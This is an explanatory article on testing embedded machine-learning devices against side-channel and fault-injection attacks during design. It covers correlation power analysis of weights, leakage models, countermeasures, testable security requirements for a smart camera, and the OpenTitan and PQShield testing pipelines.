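# Building side-channel and fault evaluation into the design of embedded machine learning

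## What an embedded model can leak and how faults change its output

Embedded machine learning means running a trained model on the device that collects the data, such as a wearable health monitor or a smart camera, instead of on a server. Anyone who holds the device can measure it while it works. Its power use and electromagnetic emission are side channels, physical by-products that vary with the numbers it processes. An attacker who records them can work out parts of the model or of a user's data. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the device on purpose, for example with a very short drop in the supply voltage, so that it computes a wrong answer. Both techniques come from attacks on cryptographic hardware such as smart cards. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) dates the first side-channel results on neural networks to 2018.

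Side-channel and fault evaluation means testing one's own product against side-channel and fault attacks during development, early enough for the results to change the model, the software or the chip. There is much less research on the security of embedded machine learning devices than on the devices themselves. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted about 347 publications from 2015 to 2023 on models, hardware and software for the smallest class of device, and 9 on their security.

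### Inference as repeated multiplication and addition

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers learned in training, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Inference is the running of the finished network on a new input, and most of it is one operation repeated many thousands or millions of times: multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running sum. This is the multiply-and-accumulate step. With $z_i$ for the running sum, $w_i$ for the weight and $x_i$ for the input, it reads

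$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i$, starting from $z_0 = 0$.

How many of these steps happen at once depends on the hardware. A microcontroller, a small processor with its memory on the same chip, executes instructions in sequence, so it mostly computes the products one after another. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of a few hundred kilobytes of memory, a clock of 40 to 400 MHz and a power budget of milliwatts. One board that Huckelberry and colleagues list has 640 kilobytes of memory and runs at 120 MHz, while a phone in the same table has 8 gigabytes and runs at 3.2 GHz. Such a microcontroller has little room for protective measures.

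An FPGA is a chip whose logic and wiring engineers configure after manufacture. The network becomes a circuit on the chip, so it needs no stream of instructions. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source tool that turns trained models into FPGA designs, explains that many FPGAs contain ready-made blocks for multiply-and-accumulate steps and that designers can also build these steps from small look-up tables. Several copies of this hardware can work in parallel. Where space is short, designers use folding, in which one piece of hardware computes a layer over several clock cycles.

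An edge accelerator is a processor built for neural networks. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) describes the usual layout as an array of multiply-and-accumulate units beside fast on-chip memory, which takes less energy to access than external memory. Small graphics processors for robots and cameras, such as NVIDIA's Jetson boards, do the same job with more general hardware.

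Developers usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then convert the weights to small integers, a step called quantisation. They usually divide each weight by a scale factor, round the result and, where necessary, add an offset. With a scale of 0.02 and no offset, a weight of 0.46 becomes 23. An 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127 and takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number. Abushahla and colleagues put the energy of an 8-bit multiply-and-accumulate step at about a twentieth of that of a 32-bit one. Quantisation also matters to an attacker, because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, compared with more than four billion bit patterns for a 32-bit one.

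### Why power use depends on data

A digital chip represents each bit as a voltage on a tiny conductor. When a bit changes, transistors switch and charge moves, whereas a bit that stays the same draws almost no current. The current at any moment therefore depends on how many bits are changing, which depends on the data. Méndez Real and Salvador attribute physical side channels in general to this switching activity. An oscilloscope on the supply line can record the current, and a probe held near the chip can pick up the electromagnetic field it creates. A recording of one run of the device is called a trace.

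To use traces, an analyst needs a leakage model, which is a rule that predicts power from data. One such model uses the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the old and new content of a register. Another uses the Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in the new content. If a register goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), the Hamming distance is 4 and the Hamming weight is 1. The two are equal when the old content was zero.

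The right leakage model depends on the device. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2022), in *SCA Strikes Back*, used the Hamming weight for microcontrollers, where it closely matches the leakage from writing a result to memory. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, applied both the Hamming-weight and Hamming-distance models to the running sum in simulation. They needed about 5,000 noise-free traces under the Hamming-distance model and 20,000 under the Hamming-weight model to rebuild a small image classifier with its original accuracy.

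### Finding a weight by correlation

Correlation power analysis (CPA) ranks guesses of a secret by how well the power use they predict matches the traces. Suppose a device multiplies known inputs by a secret 8-bit weight, and its power use follows the Hamming weight of the product. The analyst predicts the power use for every possible weight and compares the predictions with the traces.

| Input | Product if the weight is 23 | 1 bits | Product if the weight is 5 | 1 bits |
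|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 (10111) | 4 | 5 (101) | 2 |
| 2 | 46 (101110) | 4 | 10 (1010) | 2 |
| 3 | 69 (1000101) | 3 | 15 (1111) | 4 |

The device should draw slightly less power on the third input than on the first two if the weight is 23, and more if it is 5. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the predicted and measured power match, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for a perfect inverse relationship. If the weight is 23 and the traces are noise-free, a guess of 23 scores 1 and a guess of 5 scores −1.

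Three inputs are too few in practice, even without noise. Batina and colleagues pick the guess with the highest absolute correlation, and 23 and 5 tie. Adding inputs 4 and 5 breaks the tie, because the weight 23 predicts 4 and 5 one-bits for them, while the weight 5 predicts 2 and 3. The wrong guess then has a correlation of about −0.4, while the right one stays at 1. No number of inputs can separate the weights 23 and 46 from their products alone, because doubling a number shifts its bits without changing how many are 1. The analyst has to wait until the device adds the product to a running sum that is not zero. With an old sum of 1 and an input of 1, the weight 23 gives 24, which has two 1 bits, and the weight 46 gives 47, which has five.

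The analyst then repeats the method through the network. *Double Strike* (2026) explains that once the analyst has the earlier weights, the only unknown in the next running sum is the next weight. After recovering a whole layer, the analyst can calculate the inputs to the next one. Hardware that computes many products at once makes this harder because each trace then combines their power use. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier attack in which even two parallel channels made the analysis harder.

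Neural networks are also harder to attack with CPA than ciphers are. A cipher scrambles its data, so a slightly wrong key guess leads to an unrelated prediction, whereas neighbouring weights in a multiply-and-accumulate step lead to similar predictions. In noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, fewer than ten traces were enough to recover the full key of the AES cipher, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer network exactly. They then added noise at a level they had estimated from published measurements on a graphics processor. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 33.9% of the first-layer weights of a larger trained network and under 2% of the second-layer weights.

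These figures are weak evidence that an 8-bit product is safe. Much of the difficulty came from floating-point rounding, which often makes two neighbouring weights produce the same running sum. Integer sums are not rounded as long as they fit in their register. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer models and acknowledge that they may be easier to attack. An attacker also does not need to recover every bit, since 5,000 traces were enough to make an equally accurate copy of the same network.

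CPA as described so far is a non-profiled attack, because the analyst assumes a leakage model and needs only the target device. In a profiled attack, the analyst first loads a similar device with known weights and measures its traces for each class of data. The analyst builds statistical templates from these measurements, then uses them to pick the weight that makes the target's traces most probable. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) built templates from 50,000 traces on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They then needed 171 traces to recover one 32-bit weight exactly with a 99% success rate. They attacked only the first weight of the first layer, and they used the same board for profiling and attack, so they did not have to deal with differences between chips. A development team can do the same, because it has the board and knows the weights.

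The team can also start with a simpler test of whether the traces depend on secret data at all. One such test is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which compares the means of two groups of traces.

### What researchers have recovered

Weights are the most studied target because training them is expensive. In an attack first published in 2019, Batina and colleagues rebuilt a small convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, layer by layer from electromagnetic traces of a Cortex-M3 microcontroller. The copy classified 78.1% of test images correctly, compared with 78.5% for the original. Qaiss and colleagues regard the demonstrations up to 2026 as limited to toy examples or the first layers of larger networks, and know of no one who has extracted a complete trained model of realistic depth from an edge device.

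The coarse shape of a trace reveals the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye in traces from a microcontroller that computes one neuron at a time. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, combined electromagnetic emission with timing to tell architectures apart on far more parallel hardware. Many products use a published architecture, so little is lost if it leaks. An attacker still has to identify it first, because CPA on the weights requires it.

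For a user, a leak of the input matters more than a leak of the model. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, recovered images of handwritten digits from the power use of an FPGA accelerator, the first attack of its kind. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), small greyscale images remained the usual target for years afterwards. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reconstructed both images and audio. He used voltage sensors on the FPGA itself, so an attacker needs access to part of the same chip but no probe or physical access.

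Semantic leakage reveals what an input means, such as its class, without revealing the input itself. This may be enough for an attacker. For example, if a heart monitor leaks that it has just classified a beat as abnormal, it discloses private information even if nobody can reconstruct the signal. Meyers recovered a network's output labels from power use alone, but from networks he had trained to leak more. The result is a reason to be wary of models from untrusted suppliers, but it is weaker evidence about models that a team has trained honestly.

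### Masking and shuffling

Masking, one of two ideas from cryptography that recur among the countermeasures, splits each secret value into random shares. To mask the weight 23, a device might draw the random number 200 and compute a second share of 79, since 200 + 79 = 279 and 279 − 256 = 23. It multiplies each share by the input separately and combines the results only at the end, drawing new random numbers on every run. A real design would use a modulus larger than 256 to make room for the running sum. Each share alone is random and reveals nothing about the weight, so an attacker has to combine the leakage of both. Addition and multiplication by a known input are easy to mask this way, but ReLU is harder because the sign of the sum depends on both shares together. Batina and colleagues note that a proposal to mask neural networks followed soon after the first practical recovery of a model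 from an FPGA.

Shuffling runs independent operations in a new random order each time. It works well for the products within a neuron because their sum is the same in any order. The attacker no longer knows which product a given moment in the trace belongs to. However, every product still appears somewhere in the trace, and the correlation can reappear with enough traces. Both measures take time, memory or chip area.

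### How faults arise and what they do

A chip's logic must settle between two clock ticks, before a storage element called a flip-flop captures the result. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains most fault injection as a violation of this timing. A drop in voltage slows the logic, and an early clock tick leaves it too little time to settle, so either can make the flip-flop capture a wrong value. An electromagnetic pulse can have the same effect by inducing a brief voltage in one region of the chip. A laser flips stored bits more directly, by creating currents in the transistors it hits. The cost estimates below come from the same paper.

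| Method | Part of the chip affected | Equipment cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Often the whole chip | 50 to 600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse (EMFI) | A small region | 4,000 to over 10,000 |
| Laser | Down to a single bit, after removal of the chip's covering | 500 to over 50,000 |

Liu and colleagues also report success rates of 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a separate experiment on a different target, so the figures support little beyond the ranking.

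A fault has one of two basic effects on the software. The first is altered data. In 8 bits, the weight 23 is 00010111. Flipping the lowest bit gives 22, which hardly matters, but flipping the highest bit, which carries the sign, gives −105. At the scale used earlier, that changes the weight from 0.46 to −2.10. A flip can change an integer only by a limited amount. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) contrasts this with floating-point numbers, where a flip in the exponent can change a value enormously.

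The other effect is a skipped instruction. If a processor skips the instruction that adds a product, the running sum lacks one term. If it skips the jump back to the start of the loop, the sum lacks every remaining term, and the neuron passes on the partial sum as if it were complete. An electromagnetic pulse can cause either effect, according to Breier and colleagues.

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier entries on physical faults in neural networks, dated 2018 to 2026. Ten report changed data, six report skipped instructions, and the table doesn't give the effect for the remaining one. All six instruction skips occurred on microcontrollers, as expected, because a network built as an FPGA circuit has no instructions to skip. The attacks aimed to cause a wrong classification in 15 entries and to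 extract the model in the other two.

### The usual order of development

A team trains the model on ordinary computers, quantises it and compiles it for the target. For a microcontroller, the team often uses a converter such as TensorFlow Lite, which merges neighbouring operations and plans memory use in advance, as Breier and colleagues describe. Chip makers also offer their own tools, such as X-CUBE-AI for the STM32 family (*From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*, 2025). For an FPGA, Schulte and colleagues present a tool that takes the trained model and a file of settings, such as the number format and degree of parallelism, and produces code from which a vendor's compiler builds the circuit. The team then integrates the model with sensors, firmware and power supply, and the product goes into manufacture. If the product contains a new chip, the team must send the chip's design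 to the factory well before then, a step called tape-out.

A firmware update after the sale replaces the device's entire software stack, including the model, according to *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025). Huckelberry and colleagues warn that attackers may use the update channel to copy the model in transit or substitute their own.

Leakage depends on decisions at nearly all of these steps. Quantisation fixes how many bits can switch, the compiler sets the order in which values enter a register, and the circuit determines how many products are computed at once. A team can therefore learn little from a trained model on a server about what the finished device will leak. Measuring the leakage requires the hardware, and by the time it exists the team has already made most of these decisions.

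Each step also builds on the ones before, so problems found late are harder to fix. If a team finds on a development board that the order of operations exposes a weight, a programmer can change the code and recompile it. If the team finds this after integration, it also has to repeat the tests of speed, memory, battery life and accuracy that the old code had passed. On an FPGA, the team can still ship a new circuit. In a fixed chip after tape-out, a leak in the multiplier stays until the next version of the chip. Until then, the only remedy is software, and the device may not have enough spare memory or time to run it. Some devices in the field never connect to a network, so they won't receive a software update, and an update can't recover weights that an attacker has already extracted.

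## Setting a security target and placing the tests in the design stages

A team can act on a test result only if it has agreed beforehand what counts as a failure. The requirement "the model must not leak" doesn't define failure well enough, because every working chip leaks to some degree and any device could pass or fail depending on how long the tester spends on it. A testable requirement names the asset the team wants to protect, describes what the attacker can do, and sets a limit on something the team can measure.

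Writing a test procedure takes expertise even for ordinary security chips. According to *An Open Source Ecosystem for Implementation Security Testing* (2024), researchers have proposed many metrics, but an expert still has to turn them into a working, reliable procedure.

### Assets and measures

*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) lists three things an attacker may want from a deployed network: its inputs, its architecture, and its weights and biases. Fault injection also puts the correctness of the network's answers at risk. Few products need to protect all of these. A home camera that runs a freely downloadable network has no secret weights, but its pictures may be private. The team should write down which assets it leaves out, because a customer may otherwise assume that a passed evaluation covers them.

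| Asset | Measure | Result for a perfect device |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Traces needed to recover a weight | No number of traces is enough |
| Class of a user's input | Accuracy of guessing the class from traces, compared with chance | Same as chance: 10% for ten equally common classes |
| Correct answers | Accuracy lost per injected fault | No loss |

The table has no separate row for the model's architecture. An attacker needs to know the architecture before attacking the weights, so a careful team gives it to the tester at the start. Otherwise the design may pass only because the tester got the layer sizes wrong.

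Each measure needs a precise definition, or two testers will get different numbers from the same device. "Recovering" a weight can mean recovering all of its bits or only some. The survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues includes attacks on 32-bit weights that recovered 7 or 8 bits, whereas Fillo and colleagues recovered all 32.

A team can also fix the number of traces and count how often the attack succeeds. *Defending Side Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel Level Parallelization* reports the average success rate and the average rank of the correct weight among 256 guesses. On the original accelerator, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time, with an average rank below 1.5. Changing how the hardware computes in parallel lowered the success rate to below 4.5% for VGG-16 and MobileNet, with average ranks between 100 and 130. Blind guessing gives an average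 rank of 128.5, so the traces were nearly useless to the attacker. For LeNet-5, the success rate was still about 24%. A team with a 5% limit on the success rate would have accepted the new design for VGG-16 and MobileNet but rejected it for LeNet-5.

For the input class, "chance" has to mean the accuracy of an attacker's best guess without any traces. If 95% of heartbeats are normal, an attacker who always answers "normal" is right 95% of the time. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Focus Session* by using a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, for which chance is 10%. They ran an image classifier on an FPGA and trained a second network to guess each picture's class from the electromagnetic traces. The second network was right 43.8% of the time with the default build of the classifier, and between 26.6% and 50.2% of the time with other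 builds. A team can therefore learn little about its own device from a published figure for a similar model.

When measuring accuracy under faults, it is better to count only the pulses that changed something inside the device, because an average over all pulses understates the effect of a successful attack. For example, suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and electromagnetic pulses succeed about 2% of the time, the rate given earlier. Even if every successful pulse ruins the answer, accuracy averaged over all pulses falls only to 88.2%, although an attacker who keeps trying will succeed about once in 50 pulses.

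Testers should also separate wrong answers from crashes, which the device can detect. Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, flipped bits in the weights of small networks on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller. Flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights tended to crash the program and rarely produced an unnoticed wrong answer.

Samwel points out in *Automation for Side-Channel and Security Testing of Hardware IP* that TVLA gives no estimate of actual security. It is still a tempting measure because it has a ready-made limit, with testers reporting leakage where the test statistic goes above 4.5 or below −4.5. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) say they know of no other established leakage assessment in use on neural networks. If the two groups of traces come from different inputs, an unprotected network will nearly always fail the test because it is computing with different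 numbers. The team cannot learn from that failure how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight.

Passing TVLA is also weak evidence that an implementation doesn't leak. Mikulec and colleagues tested a network protected by shuffling and found leakage at points where TVLA had reported none. They recovered one byte of a weight using points chosen with their own test.

TVLA can also raise false alarms. With a limit of 4.5, each point of a trace has a chance of about 6.8 in a million of crossing the limit by luck. The traces that Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues recorded generally had at least 500,000 points, so three or four points would cross it by luck. A team that uses TVLA should count a crossing only if it recurs at the same point in a second set of traces. Even then, TVLA is more useful as an early warning than as the security requirement.

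### What the attacker can do

The attacks surveyed by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues share a few assumptions. The attacker is close to the device, can record and analyse its power use or electromagnetic emission, and has an identical device to practise on, while the target device has no countermeasures. A team can start from these assumptions and adapt them to each asset.

An attacker who wants the weights can buy the product, open the case and run it for weeks on inputs they choose, but one who wants a user's data has to get to that user's device. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Their example is about model theft, but the same probe would also pick up emissions that depend on the patient's scan. An attacker who wants the user's data can't choose the inputs and may get only one trace of each.

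The number of traces an attacker can record depends on the time available. If a device runs its model 20 times a second, 100,000 traces take less than an hour and a half and a million take about 14 hours. The team needs as long to record the same number, and it has to fit the test between two builds. The limit in the requirement is therefore often the number of traces the team has time to record. A determined attacker may record more, and the team should state this next to the limit.

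An attack model trained on a practice device may not work on a different build. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues built their classifier in four ways and tried each attack model on the other three builds. The models mostly did no better than chance, and the best result was about 15%. This offers little protection for a mass-market product, because an attacker can buy a copy with the same build. It can also mislead the team's own testers. If they reuse an old attack model on a new build, the device may appear to have stopped leaking when only the pattern of the leakage has changed, so they have to train the attack again for each build.

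### A requirement for a small image classifier

Suppose a smart camera sorts pictures into ten classes. Its model has 8-bit weights, runs on a microcontroller 20 times a second and is right 90% of the time. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Asset | Attacker | The camera passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owns the camera, chooses the inputs and knows the architecture; records 50,000 traces from a practice camera with known weights and 1 million from the target | The tester recovers all 8 bits of at most 5 out of 100 randomly chosen first-layer weights |
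| Class of a picture | Has a probe on someone else's camera and can't choose the inputs; has 9,000 labelled traces from a practice camera and gets one trace per picture | The tester names the right class for at most 15% of 1,000 new pictures, 100 from each class |
| Correct answers | Owns the camera, has equipment for electromagnetic pulses and knows when each layer starts | Accuracy is at least 85% over 1,000 runs with one effective pulse each, at the most damaging setting the tester has found |

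The limit of 5 weights allows for some lucky guesses. If all 256 values were equally common, guessing would get 0.4 of 100 weights right on average. But trained weights tend to cluster near zero. If 8 of the 100 weights are zero, an attacker who always guesses zero exceeds the limit without recording any traces. The tester should therefore leave the most common value out of the sample.

An unprotected camera would very probably fail this part, given that Fillo and colleagues needed 171 traces on a similar microcontroller. Karazuba, writing for the chip company Rambus, quotes researchers whose attack on an unprotected network on an FPGA succeeded with 200 traces. The team therefore learns before it writes any code that it must either add a countermeasure or take the weights off the list of assets and accept that an attacker can extract them.

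Luck matters less in the test for a picture's class. With 1,000 pictures, an attack on a camera that leaks nothing would score between about 8% and 12% in 19 out of 20 tests, so a score above 15% almost certainly means leakage. All the builds that Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues measured would have failed, though they ran a different network on different hardware. The condition of one trace per picture also needs checking against how people use the product. A camera that watches an empty hallway processes nearly the same picture thousands of times, and an attacker can average the traces to reduce noise, so the requirement for such a camera should allow the attacker many traces per picture.

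In the fault test, the camera would get about 900 of the 1,000 pictures right without pulses and must still get 850 right with them. A run that the camera aborts counts as right because no wrong answer leaves the device. The tester reports the number of aborted runs separately, since a camera that aborts every run is secure but useless. The requirement specifies the most damaging setting because an attacker will search for it, and an average over random positions and moments would hide its effect.

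### What to test at each stage

A team can check the whole requirement only when the camera is finished, but it can look for many causes of failure much earlier. In the table, a kernel is the compiled routine that does a layer's arithmetic.

| Stage | What the team can test | What a failure can still change | Who receives the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and quantisation | Accuracy after simulated bit flips; weight recovery from simulated traces | Architecture, number format, training | Machine-learning engineer |
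| Compiled kernels | Bit flips in the actual memory layout; real traces if the chip already exists | Order of operations, memory layout, choice of library | Firmware engineer |
| RTL | Simulated leakage and faults, block by block | Any part of the circuit | Designer of the block |
| Netlist | Whether synthesis has undone a countermeasure | Synthesis settings, or the RTL | Block designer and synthesis engineer |
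| FPGA prototype | Real traces of the circuit and software together | Circuit and software | Hardware and firmware leads |
| Chip | Real traces and physical faults on the final hardware | Software and model; the circuit only in the next version | Firmware engineer and designers of the next chip |
| Release | The full requirement on the production software | Settings, security claims, release date | Whoever approves the release |

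Only a team that designs its own chip goes through all of these stages. A team that buys a microcontroller never sees the chip's RTL or netlist, but it can record real traces as soon as its first kernel compiles. If the product contains an FPGA, the team can prototype on the same type of chip, so the measurements apply more directly to the product.

Before the model runs on its target device, a simulation like that of Qaiss and colleagues can help an engineer choose between two number formats, but it can't reliably predict how many traces an attacker will need on real hardware. Simulated fault results are somewhat more reliable, because flipping a bit of a stored weight has the same arithmetic effect on a laptop as on the target.

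Compilation then determines where each weight sits in memory. Guimarães and colleagues tested the compiled program on the board. They used a debugger to flip one random bit in a layer's weights, ran the program on all the test pictures and compared its answers with those of the undamaged program. If no answer changed, they left that bit flipped and flipped another. Once an answer changed, they restored the weights and started again, until they had 100 wrong answers for each layer.

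Guimarães and colleagues found that networks with 4-bit weights tolerated fewer bit flips when two weights shared a byte than when each had its own, because the unused bits had absorbed some of the damage. Testing only the trained model would miss this difference, since both versions have the same weights. The finding should go to the firmware engineer, who can use more memory to make the network tolerate more flips. The study was concerned with radiation, which flips bits at random. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may need fewer flips, so the study's counts do not give a safe limit.

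At RTL, how often a team can run a test depends on how long it takes. *SPARC* (2026) presents a tool that simulates the power use of a processor design and ranks the signals responsible for leakage. On one processor, the tool took less than 25 minutes for AES and around 10 hours for Kyber-512, a newer and much larger algorithm. A team could run the short test after every change and the long one overnight. The ranking also shows who should receive the finding. For example, a designer can clear a register that still holds a secret and test again the same day. *SPARC* tests only cryptography. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues list this kind of simulation for neural networks on FPGAs as future work.

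A circuit that passes side-channel tests at RTL can fail them as a netlist. Synthesis tools optimize a circuit for size and efficiency while preserving its function. A countermeasure such as masking depends on extra operations in a strict order, and a synthesis tool may merge or reorder them. The outputs stay correct, so ordinary functional tests do not reveal the problem.

*No TPU Left Behind* (2025) describes how to retrofit side-channel protection to a finished chip, Google's Edge TPU accelerator for small devices. The test before release differs from the earlier ones mainly by using the software customers will get, with debugging features off and the final compiler settings.

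Each finding should include the asset, the build, the layer or operation and the number of traces. A machine-learning engineer can't tell from an unexplained TVLA plot whether to change the number format or call the hardware team.

### OpenTitan's development cycle

The fullest public example of such a plan comes from OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip that stores keys and performs cryptography. lowRISC, the not-for-profit company that manages the project, has described the order of the tests and assumes from the start that the attacker has physical possession of the chip.

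During development, engineers mostly use software. One tool proves that the circuit never combines the shares of a masked secret, and another simulates the circuit and tests whether its internal values depend on the secret. Other tools simulate faults. The engineers run the masking tools on new designs and again before tape-out. They also measure side-channel leakage on an FPGA before they close the design and again before tape-out. These measurements are slow, but the earlier software checks reduce how often the team has to repeat them. lowRISC does not inject physical faults into its FPGA prototypes, because these tests would reveal little about the final chip. Partner organisations then test the finished chip under real conditions, including its noise and analogue protections.

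The measurements on the FPGA and the chip use the same test framework, which lowRISC describes in a separate article. One part of the framework runs on a laboratory computer and controls the oscilloscope or the fault equipment, and the other is firmware on the device under test. For a leakage test of AES, the firmware receives the key and the data, puts the device in a known state, and switches on a pin just before the operation to start the oscilloscope recording. It then sends the result to the computer, which stores it and can run TVLA on the traces. In a fault test, the firmware also checks for corrupted registers and alarms.

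The framework has more than 230 tests. Some isolate a single hardware block or even a single type of instruction, which helps to locate a weakness. Others run the complete cryptographic library as a customer would, which shows whether the countermeasures work together. Partners and certification laboratories use the same framework, so an outside laboratory can repeat a measurement the developers made months earlier.

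A team could test a neural network in much the same way. The firmware would load an image, clear the memory that held the previous image, switch the pin on at the start of a layer and return the predicted class. Narrow tests would each cover one kernel, and broad tests would cover a complete run of the model.

OpenTitan also uses continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests every proposed change to the code. According to OpenTitan's *Penetration Testing Framework*, a guide for developers, these tests compare the test framework's responses with reference values to check that the framework still works and that the device still gives the expected results. They do not measure the leakage of every change, so a change that made AES leak more but left its output correct could pass. A single part of the more thorough fault simulation can take several hours, according to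 the same guide, so the automatic tests include only a smaller set of examples. OpenTitan still makes the full leakage measurements only at the two points before tape-out and on the finished chip.

### PQShield's measurement queue

PQShield, a company that develops cryptography to withstand quantum computers, has automated more of the measurement itself. In the pipeline that Samwel presents, a server takes the latest commit, or saved version of the code, and builds a bitstream, the file that configures an FPGA. The test then joins a queue for one of nine measurement set-ups. The set-up that Samwel describes has an FPGA board and an oscilloscope. Afterwards, the server archives the plots and publishes a report on an internal website. The company works fully remotely, so engineers must be able to start a measurement and read the result without visiting the laboratory.

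The pipeline doesn't test every part of a requirement like the one for the camera. PQShield's testers run separate attacks, including CPA and template attacks, on specific weaknesses to estimate how many traces an attacker would need to recover a key. This suggests that a sensible approach is to use an automatic test on each new build to detect changes and have a specialist measure the number of traces at a few chosen points. Samwel also lists simulation of side channels and faults as future additions to the pipeline.

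### Comparable work in machine learning

OpenTitan and PQShield both protect cryptography. No published pipeline appears to measure a neural network's leakage automatically each time someone changes the model or its hardware, though chip makers may have private ones.

The closest public work comes from CeCaS, a German project to develop a central computer for cars. *Multi-Partner Project* (Gutermann, Serdyuk et al., 2026) describes virtual prototypes, which are software models of a complete chip that can run programs before the hardware exists. The project added a power model to estimate the side-channel leakage of neural network accelerators, and it can also simulate faults in the virtual prototypes. A separate tool injects faults into an RTL simulation or an FPGA version of the design, which gives results closer to the real circuit.

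CeCaS therefore covers several of the early stages for machine learning and addresses both leakage and faults. Gutermann and colleagues present these as design tools and give no leakage measurements, pass limits or schedule of repeated tests. A team that wants a routine like PQShield's for a neural network will have to assemble it. The team can use much the same FPGA boards, oscilloscopes and job queue, but has to write its own tests for weights, input classes and wrong answers.

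## Estimating leakage before the chip exists

A team that designs its own accelerator can calculate power traces before the chip is made. A simulator runs the design on a set of inputs and logs which bits change in each clock cycle. A power model estimates the power use in each cycle from these changes, and the sequence of estimates is a simulated trace. The team can run CPA or TVLA on simulated traces as it would on measured ones. It can also look up every internal signal, whereas an oscilloscope records only the chip's combined power use. This lets an engineer find the register that causes a leak as well as the moment when it leaks.

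### Choosing the level of detail

Designers can simulate a chip at several levels of detail, from a program that reproduces only its arithmetic to a model of its full wiring layout. More detailed simulations produce more realistic power traces but take longer. In *SoK: Design Tools for Side-Channel-Aware Implementations*, Buhan, Batina and colleagues (2022) explain that each level adds its own sources of data-dependent power use, so a simulation misses those that appear only at more detailed levels.

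An RTL simulation cannot show glitches because RTL contains no gate delays. When two signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, the gate's output can switch briefly before it settles. (These glitches are unrelated to the voltage and clock glitches of fault injection.) This switching uses power, and in a masked circuit it can briefly combine two shares of a secret.

| Level | What the simulation represents | What it misses | Time for a leakage test of AES |
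|---|---|---|---|
| System model | Arithmetic and register contents | How the circuit carries out the arithmetic | No published figure |
| RTL | Registers and signals in each clock cycle | Gates and glitches | 24 to 44 minutes |
| Macro-cell | Blocks such as adders and multiplexers | Glitches | 1 to 25 minutes |
| Netlist | Individual gates | Effects of the layout, such as interference between neighbouring wires | About 31 hours |
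| Layout | Positions of gates and wires | Least of all | Over a month (estimate) |

The RTL, netlist and layout times come from one tool in the survey by Buhan and colleagues, and the tool's developers tried it on two AES circuits. The macro-cell times come from *SPARC* and apply to AES software on three processors, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. A netlist test takes at least 40 times as long as an RTL test, so a designer can repeat an RTL test several times a day but has to plan a netlist test in advance.

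Weighting the bit changes in an RTL trace can make it more realistic. An RTL simulation usually counts every bit change equally, although a wire that feeds ten gates takes more charge than a wire that feeds one. *VeriSide-II* (Farnaghinejad, Ruospo and colleagues, 2026) weights each change by the number of signals that depend on it and the length of the chain of logic behind it. On a small test circuit, this raised the correlation with netlist power from 0.907 to 0.931. The gain was small because plain counting already did well on this circuit. Weighting by chain length alone made the result worse. The tool adds only a few seconds to a simulation, and Farnaghinejad and colleagues recommend it for ranking RTL variants and deciding where to use slower methods.

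### A system model of a small accelerator

Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023), in *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, simulated an attack on neural-network hardware at the earliest of these levels. SystemC is a C++-based standard for modelling hardware and software together before a circuit exists. They modelled a systolic array, which is a grid of processing elements that each hold one weight. An element multiplies its weight by an input, adds the partial sum from its neighbour and passes the result on without using memory. The array had three rows and three columns, with 8-bit inputs and weights and 18-bit sums. In a column with inputs $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and weights $b_1, b_2, b_3$, the registers fill one after another:

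$R_1 = a_1 b_1$, then $R_2 = a_2 b_2 + R_1$, then $R_3 = a_3 b_3 + R_2$.

The power model estimates how much power each element uses in every clock cycle. For the arithmetic, it breaks the multiplication down into additions and adds up the estimates for the one-bit adders involved. The estimate for a one-bit adder is between 0 and 3 units, depending on its inputs. A bit that goes from 0 to 1 counts as one unit and any other bit counts as zero, because a rising bit draws much more power than a falling one. For the register, the estimate is the Hamming distance between the old and new sums. The estimates for all nine elements together give one point of the simulated trace.

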